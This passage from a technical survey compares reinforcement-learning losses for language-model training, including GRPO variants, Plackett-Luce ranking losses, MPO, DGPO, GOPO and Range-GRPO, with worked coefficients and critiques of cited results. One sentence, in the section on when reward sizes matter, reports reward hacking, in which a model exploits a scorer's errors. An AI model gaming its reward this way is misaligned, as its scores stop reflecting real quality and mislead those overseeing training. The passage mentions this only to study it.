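Yari and Koto report one score per setting and no repeated training runs. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) gives a range for each score in its comparison of GRPO variants. On one benchmark, GRPO's Pass@1 was 10.3% ± 0.5 points, and the range at 64 attempts was ± 1.5 points. Dr. GRPO's lead in Pass@1 was only 0.7 points. Similar ranges would help show which of AMIR-GRPO's smaller gains are reliable.

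Two other differences from GRPO could improve the scores even if the logistic comparison itself contributed nothing. First, the pairwise term enlarges the part of the gradient that comes from rewards. AdamW largely cancels the change in the gradient's overall size, but the KL penalty still makes up a smaller share of each update. Second, averaging over all pairs in the batch gives more weight to prompts with many pairs.

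A GRPO run with a weaker KL penalty would test the first possibility. To test the second, a trainer could replace the pairwise term with fixed win-minus-loss counts, averaged over the same batch. This would keep the initial ordering and prompt weights but remove the dependence on the current policy. Li and colleagues show that GRPO already contrasts every correct output with every incorrect one when rewards only mark outputs as right or wrong, so finding that a contrast helps would not be enough.

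The additional computation also complicates the comparison. Yari and Koto report "average temporal overheads". If these refer to training time, ordinary GRPO could have trained for up to 37.5% more steps in the same period. But the phrase appears in an analysis of memory and may refer to memory averaged over the run.

*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) includes a more controlled test in a related setting. It trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same preference data, one with a paired reward signal and one with standard GRPO rewards, and kept the scorer and all other components the same. The paired version did slightly better on both MATH and HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. However, its pairs came with the data, so the test does not cover pairs derived from the rewards of a sampled group.

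## Losses over whole rankings and advantages from ranks

Yari and Koto split each ranking into pairs and add a pairwise loss to GRPO. A trainer can also put the whole ranking into one loss, compare the set of good outputs with the set of bad ones, or convert each output's rank into a GRPO advantage. All of these methods start from the same scored group and produce one coefficient per output, so their coefficients can be compared.

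### The Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. It builds a ranking by repeated choice, picking the best of all outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an output is a softmax over the outputs that remain. If $u_i=\beta h_i$ is an output's DPO score, and the outputs are numbered from best to worst, the loss is

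$$L_{\text{PL}}=-\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\log\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{G}e^{u_j}}$$

For two outputs, this is the DPO loss. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the unknown constant $Z(x)$ from DPO's derivation cancels at every step of the ranking.

Suppose the log-ratios for a, b, c and d in the group of four are −1, 1, 0 and 0.5, with $\beta=1$. The model picks a first with probability 0.064, then b from the remaining three with probability 0.506, and then c over d with probability 0.378. The whole ranking has probability 0.012, which gives a loss of 4.40. With equal log-ratios, each of the 24 possible rankings would have probability 1/24, and the loss would be 3.18.

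The Plackett-Luce coefficients are 0.936 for a, 0.020 for b, 0.262 for c and −1.217 for d. The all-pairs loss over the six pairs gives 0.405, −0.039, −0.063 and −0.303. Plackett-Luce pushes the worst output down harder than it pushes the best one up, because d is a candidate in every choice but is never chosen, so each choice pushes it down.

The same imbalance exists at the first step, when all log-ratios are zero. From best to worst, the Plackett-Luce coefficients for four outputs are 0.75, 0.42, −0.08 and −1.08, while those of the all-pairs loss are proportional to 3, 1, −1 and −3. In a group of eight, the best output has a Plackett-Luce coefficient of 0.88 and the worst −1.72. The loss initially acts most strongly on the worst output, even though the model builds the ranking from the best output down. Building it from the worst output up would reverse the imbalance.

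According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains reward models for robots, splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. Six independent comparisons among four outputs have 64 possible results, but only 24 of them form a ranking. The others contain cycles, such as a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a. Plackett-Luce assigns probability only to the 24 rankings, which makes it a more coherent model of rankings. But numerical rewards never produce cycles, so in training the pairwise and Plackett-Luce losses differ mainly in their coefficients.

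The formula also requires a strict order. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) scored five outputs for each of 3,854 prompts with a reward model and found exact ties in 11.5% of the rankings. The reward model computed the scores in a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Five outputs form ten pairs, so only about 1% of pairs were tied, but the formula can't use a ranking that contains even one tie. The paper dropped these rankings, along with those in which neighbouring outputs had similar rewards.

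A ranking without ties can still be wrong. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* therefore adds a correction for the worst possible ranking. This ranking orders the outputs from the lowest policy score to the highest, so it can be found without searching all the possible rankings, of which there are 40,320 for eight outputs.

### PRO and LiPO

Two methods from 2024, Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) and Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO), brought losses over rankings into language-model training. Leng and colleagues say that both use Plackett-Luce to extend pairwise training to full rankings. De Vries and colleagues distinguish between the two losses and say that LiPO follows LambdaRank in weighting each pair by its contribution to a ranking metric.

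Such metrics usually give the most weight to the top positions. Discounted cumulative gain, for example, divides the value of the item at position $r$ by $\log_2(1+r)$. Swapping the first and second items therefore changes this metric 5.3 times as much as swapping the third and fourth, for the same difference in value. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends LambdaRank for cases where quality at the top matters more. Weights based on these metrics favour the top of the ranking, whereas plain Plackett-Luce initially has its largest gradients at the bottom.

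### Comparing two sets

A checker that marks outputs correct or incorrect gives no order within either set. Let $P$ be the set of preferred outputs, $N$ the set of rejected ones, and $\bar u_P$ and $\bar u_N$ their mean scores. The margin loss compares these means:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(\bar u_P-\bar u_N)$$

The softmax loss compares each preferred output with all the rejected ones together:

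$$L_{\text{softmax}}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\log\frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+\sum_{j\in N}e^{u_j}}$$

With a single preferred output, this is Plackett-Luce stopped after the first choice, as *STAIF* (2026) shows in a derivation for instruction-following tasks. MPO, short for Multi-Preference Optimization, asks only what share of the total the preferred set has:

$$L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{i\in P}e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j\in P\cup N}e^{u_j}}$$

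The table gives the coefficients when a and b are correct, c and d are incorrect, and the log-ratios are again −1, 1, 0 and 0.5.

| Loss | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.387 | 0.162 | −0.250 | −0.299 |
| Margin | 0.281 | 0.281 | −0.281 | −0.281 |
| Softmax | 0.439 | 0.247 | −0.259 | −0.427 |
| MPO | 0.055 | 0.407 | −0.174 | −0.287 |

The margin loss treats all members of a set alike. With right-or-wrong rewards, its gradient and GRPO's are both multiples of the same contrast between correct and incorrect outputs. If both methods treat length the same way and no clipping applies, their gradients for each group point in the same direction throughout training. The margin loss changes only the size of a group's gradient, reducing it as the means for the correct and incorrect outputs move apart.

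The softmax loss pushes down hardest on the incorrect outputs with the highest scores. Leng and colleagues call this smooth hard-negative mining. Here the loss pushes d down 1.6 times as hard as c, compared with 1.2 times under the all-pairs loss.

MPO differs most in how it treats the correct outputs. It pushes b up 7.4 times as strongly as a, although a has the lower score. The loss depends on the preferred outputs only through their total, which increases fastest when the highest-scoring output is raised. The loss can therefore become small while some correct outputs stay far behind. MPO's original analysis, as Leng and colleagues summarise it, bounds the bias from incidental attributes of the preferred outputs. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of preferred outputs, so quadrupling that number halves the bound.

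These losses also weight prompts differently. At the first step with $\beta=1$, the coefficients of the correct outputs sum to 0.5 in every mixed group under the margin and all-pairs losses. In a group of eight with one correct output, the sum is 0.875 under softmax and MPO. With seven correct outputs, it falls to 0.5 under softmax and 0.125 under MPO. MPO thus gives the harder prompt, with one correct output, seven times the weight of the easier prompt, with seven.

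Such differences had little effect on the best scores in the experiments of Leng and colleagues.

### DGPO and weights within the sets

*DGPO* (2026) compares two sets but lets a small additional network weight their members. For each prompt, it computes

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\lambda(A^+-A^-)\big),\qquad A^{\pm}=\tau\log\sum_{y\in\mathcal G^{\pm}}w^{\pm}(y)\,e^{s(y)/\tau}$$

where $\mathcal G^+$ and $\mathcal G^-$ are the preferred and rejected sets, $s(y)$ is an output's average log-probability per token, and $\lambda$ scales the comparison. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so the outputs with the highest scores dominate both sets. With equal weights and $\tau=\lambda=1$, the formula reduces to MPO's, with average log-probabilities in place of log-ratios.

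The additional network estimates the probability $d$ that a solution fits the question, and the variance $v$ of that estimate. The weights are $d\,e^{-v}$ in the preferred set and $(1-d)\,e^{-v}$ in the rejected set. The variance of a probability estimate cannot exceed 0.25, so uncertainty alone reduces a weight by at most 22%. A further term in the loss pulls $d$ towards 1 for preferred solutions and 0 for rejected ones. As $d$ approaches these values, all the weights approach 1.

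For each of 817 mathematics problems, a larger model wrote a reverse problem, which asks for one of the original's givens. Another model then wrote three solutions to each original and reverse problem. The preferred set contains the solutions to the original problem, and the rejected set contains the solutions to its reverse, so neither set comes from ranked samples of the policy. Because the rejected solutions may be correct answers to a different question, the loss trains the model to answer the question asked, and much less to tell good reasoning from bad.

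DGPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on five benchmarks from 22.0% to 24.7%. Of that 2.7-point gain, 2.0 points came from solving three more of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. Plain supervised training on the reverse problems reached 25.2%. Starting from a model already trained on both kinds of problem, which scored 23.1%, DGPO reached 25.3%, while DPO fell to 20.4%.

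Without the network that estimates consistency, the trained base model scored 21.8%, slightly below the untrained model, so the log-sum-exp comparison alone brought no measurable gain in this test. *DGPO* nevertheless describes this version as a moderate improvement.

### GOPO and evenly spaced advantages

Ranks can also enter training without a new loss. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, keep GRPO's clipped update and KL penalty and change only the advantage. The best output in a group gets 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

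$$A_i=2-\frac{4(\rho_i-1)}{G-1}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the output's rank, and the best output has rank 1. In the group of four, the advantages are 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, compared with GRPO's 1.31, 0.40, −0.29 and −1.43.

An output with rank $\rho_i$ beats $G-\rho_i$ others and loses to $\rho_i-1$. Its wins minus losses are therefore $G+1-2\rho_i$, and the advantage can be written as

$$A_i=\frac{2}{G-1}\,(\text{wins}_i-\text{losses}_i)$$

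For a full ranking, the all-pairs loss has coefficients proportional to the same counts when $\beta$ is small or all log-ratios are equal. If both methods treat length the same way, GOPO's first update, apart from the KL penalty, is the all-pairs update multiplied by $2/\beta$. GOPO keeps these weights as the policy separates the outputs, while the all-pairs loss gradually reduces the weight of correctly ordered pairs. GPRS also replaces rewards with ranks and, when there are no ties, produces the same pattern on a smaller scale.

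Choi and colleagues, like Zhu and colleagues, who proposed GPRS, trust the order of a reward model's scores more than the distances between them. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts and eight outputs per prompt at each step. They used GPT-5 to compare the outputs of GOPO and GRPO models after the same number of steps. The table shows GOPO's win rates averaged over all reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

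| Model | Summarisation | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 53% |

In the runs that Choi and colleagues plot for these two tasks, GOPO took roughly half to three-quarters as many training steps as GRPO to reach GRPO's final validation reward. At that point, GOPO's outputs won 50% to 53% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's outputs.

Part of this speed may come from larger advantages. With eight outputs, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 under GOPO and 1 under GRPO, and both methods used the same learning rate. Like the extra term in AMIR-GRPO, the larger advantages weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. Choi and colleagues link the larger gradients to GOPO's faster movement away from the reference policy. Multiplying GOPO's advantages by 0.76 would give them the same typical size as GRPO's and separate the effect of their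 size from the effect of using ranks.

The 4-billion-parameter model's summarisation results fit this explanation. GOPO won 56% of comparisons over the first 40% of training, but only 50% over the last three checkpoints. But with the largest model, GOPO was still ahead at the end, so faster movement may not explain everything.

### When the size of a reward matters

Discarding reward sizes helps when they carry little information. *RRC* (2026) gives an example using generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing between outputs. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 when trained with rewards based on the probabilities of the judge's tokens, barely above the 30.5% it scored with an ordinary reward model. It scored 36.4% with rewards based on the judge's rankings, and adding a majority vote over eight judgements raised this to 37.8%.

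Ranks also limit the effect of extreme scores. GOPO's advantages never exceed 2 in size, whereas a single outlier in a group of eight can have a GRPO advantage of 2.65.

Rank-based advantages handle near ties poorly, because ranks give a tiny difference in reward the same weight as a large one. Suppose the rewards in the group of four were 1.0, 0.46, 0.44 and −0.2. GRPO would give the middle two outputs advantages of 0.08 and 0.04, so little would change if the reward model reversed them. GOPO would give them 0.67 and −0.67, so a reversal would make the better output less likely and the worse one more likely. *GRRM* (2026), on machine translation, warns that any wrong order within a group misdirects GRPO's updates. When outputs are almost equal, a wrong order does more harm with rank-based advantages than with GRPO's.

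GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect when all the rewards in a group are close together. In image generation, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it, in which the model exploits the scorer's errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved both the quality and the variety of outputs when the scores came from a Bradley-Terry reward model. Using ranks does not solve the problem, since GOPO assigns the full range from 2 to −2 to any group without ties. Dr. GRPO avoids it by omitting the division but is still sensitive to outliers.

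Gaps between scores can also be meaningful. In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had a language model compare 24 jokes about one headline and converted the results into ratings. The top four jokes scored 1053.4, 1053.3, 1053.1 and 1019.2, so the third was 0.3 points behind the first and 34 points ahead of the fourth. Under GOPO's formula, the advantages of the first and third jokes would differ by 0.35, and those of the third and fourth by 0.17.

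When many rewards are equal, the advantages depend heavily on the rule for ties, which Choi and colleagues do not specify. Suppose two of eight outputs are correct and the trainer breaks ties arbitrarily. The correct outputs get advantages of 2 and 1.43, but two incorrect ones also get positive advantages, 0.86 and 0.29, so training makes them more likely. If tied outputs share their average rank instead, the correct outputs get 1.71 and the incorrect ones −0.57, almost the same as GRPO's 1.73 and −0.58. Ranks therefore have no advantage over GRPO when a checker only marks outputs right or wrong, and breaking ties arbitrarily adds noise.

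### Even spacing against a bonus for the winner

*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of scale, rank and spacing. The models write programs for optimisation contests, where the best possible score is unknown. The 16 programs in each group run on the same ten hidden test cases. Scores can span thousands of points on one test case and only tens on another, so an average of raw scores mostly reflects the case with the wider range.

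RiVER ranks the programs separately on each test case and gives tied programs their average rank. The best program gets 1, the other valid ones get values between 0.5 and −0.5, and invalid ones get −1. A program's advantage is the average of these values over the test cases. The bonus for the winner is meant to keep many copies of a mediocre program from together outweighing one excellent program. With 16 valid programs and no ties, the winner supplies 35% of the total upward push on a test case, compared with 23% under evenly spaced ranks.

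The table shows ratings on unseen optimisation contests, and the average accuracy on three sets of ordinary programming problems with right-or-wrong tests.

| Source of the advantage | Qwen3-8B rating | Qwen3-8B accuracy | GLM-Z1-9B rating | GLM-Z1-9B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 845 | 48.6% | 805 | 42.8% |
| Raw scores | 903 | 48.7% | 886 | 44.7% |
| Scores rescaled per test case | 935 | 48.2% | 929 | 44.7% |
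| Evenly spaced ranks | 960 | 48.5% | 931 | 43.9% |
| Ranks with a bonus for the winner | 987 | 51.0% | 962 | 46.2% |

Rescaling the scores within each test case while keeping their relative distances raised the two models' ratings by 32 and 43 points over raw scores. Replacing the rescaled scores with evenly spaced ranks added 25 points for one model and 2 for the other. Much of the benefit of ranks here came from putting the test cases on a common scale. Evenly spaced ranks did not improve Qwen's accuracy on ordinary problems, and only the version with the bonus clearly improved both models. The accuracies are averages over three evaluation runs, so they do not reflect variation between training runs.

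### Range-GRPO and uncertain rewards

Range-GRPO, the method of Lee and colleagues, keeps the distances between rewards but gives uncertain ones less weight. For reward ranges with midpoints $c_i$ and half-widths $h_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac1G\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight of a comparison falls as the ranges widen. With $\lambda=1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the weights lie between 0.5 and 1, so the most certain comparison counts at most twice as much as the least certain one. The advantages still sum to zero.

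To build the ranges, the method has a judge model describe each output by a few features and a small model predict the reward from those features. It then uses the prediction errors on labelled examples to set the width of the ranges, with a target coverage of 90%. As the policy changes, the method gives more weight to labelled examples that resemble the current outputs.

These pairwise weights can reverse the sign of an advantage, which a separate weight for each output could not do, but this may hardly affect the update. In one group from training, the advantage of a correct output changed only from −0.002 to 0.003.

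In a synthetic test, GPT-2-small had to choose which of ten words a hidden rule ranked highest. Over three training runs, Range-GRPO averaged 39.4% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the best method that reduced each range to one number. The standard deviations were 7.7 and 14.1 points, so this lead could easily be chance. Range-GRPO's 19-point lead over UARM, which gives each output a single weight for its uncertainty, was clearer.

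The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled questions from MMLU-Pro. TraPO, the strongest competing method, selects unlabelled questions whose success rates change over time like those of labelled ones.

| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| UARM | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| TraPO | 40.6% | 52.9% |
| Range-GRPO | 42.7% | 56.6% |
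| All 2,048 prompts labelled | 41.9% | 57.8% |

Range-GRPO also needed 18% fewer generated outputs than TraPO, including the judge's. However, Lee and colleagues ran each of their own configurations only once. Changing TraPO's entropy coefficient, which controls how varied its outputs stay, shifted its averages by 2.6 and 1.2 points. The 2.1-point lead in mathematics is therefore small enough to come from an ordinary change of settings. It is also unlikely to come directly from the reward ranges, since the labelled mathematics problems used ordinary right-or-wrong rewards. The 3.7-point lead in other subjects is better evidence for the method, because the unlabelled questions that used the ranges came from those subjects.
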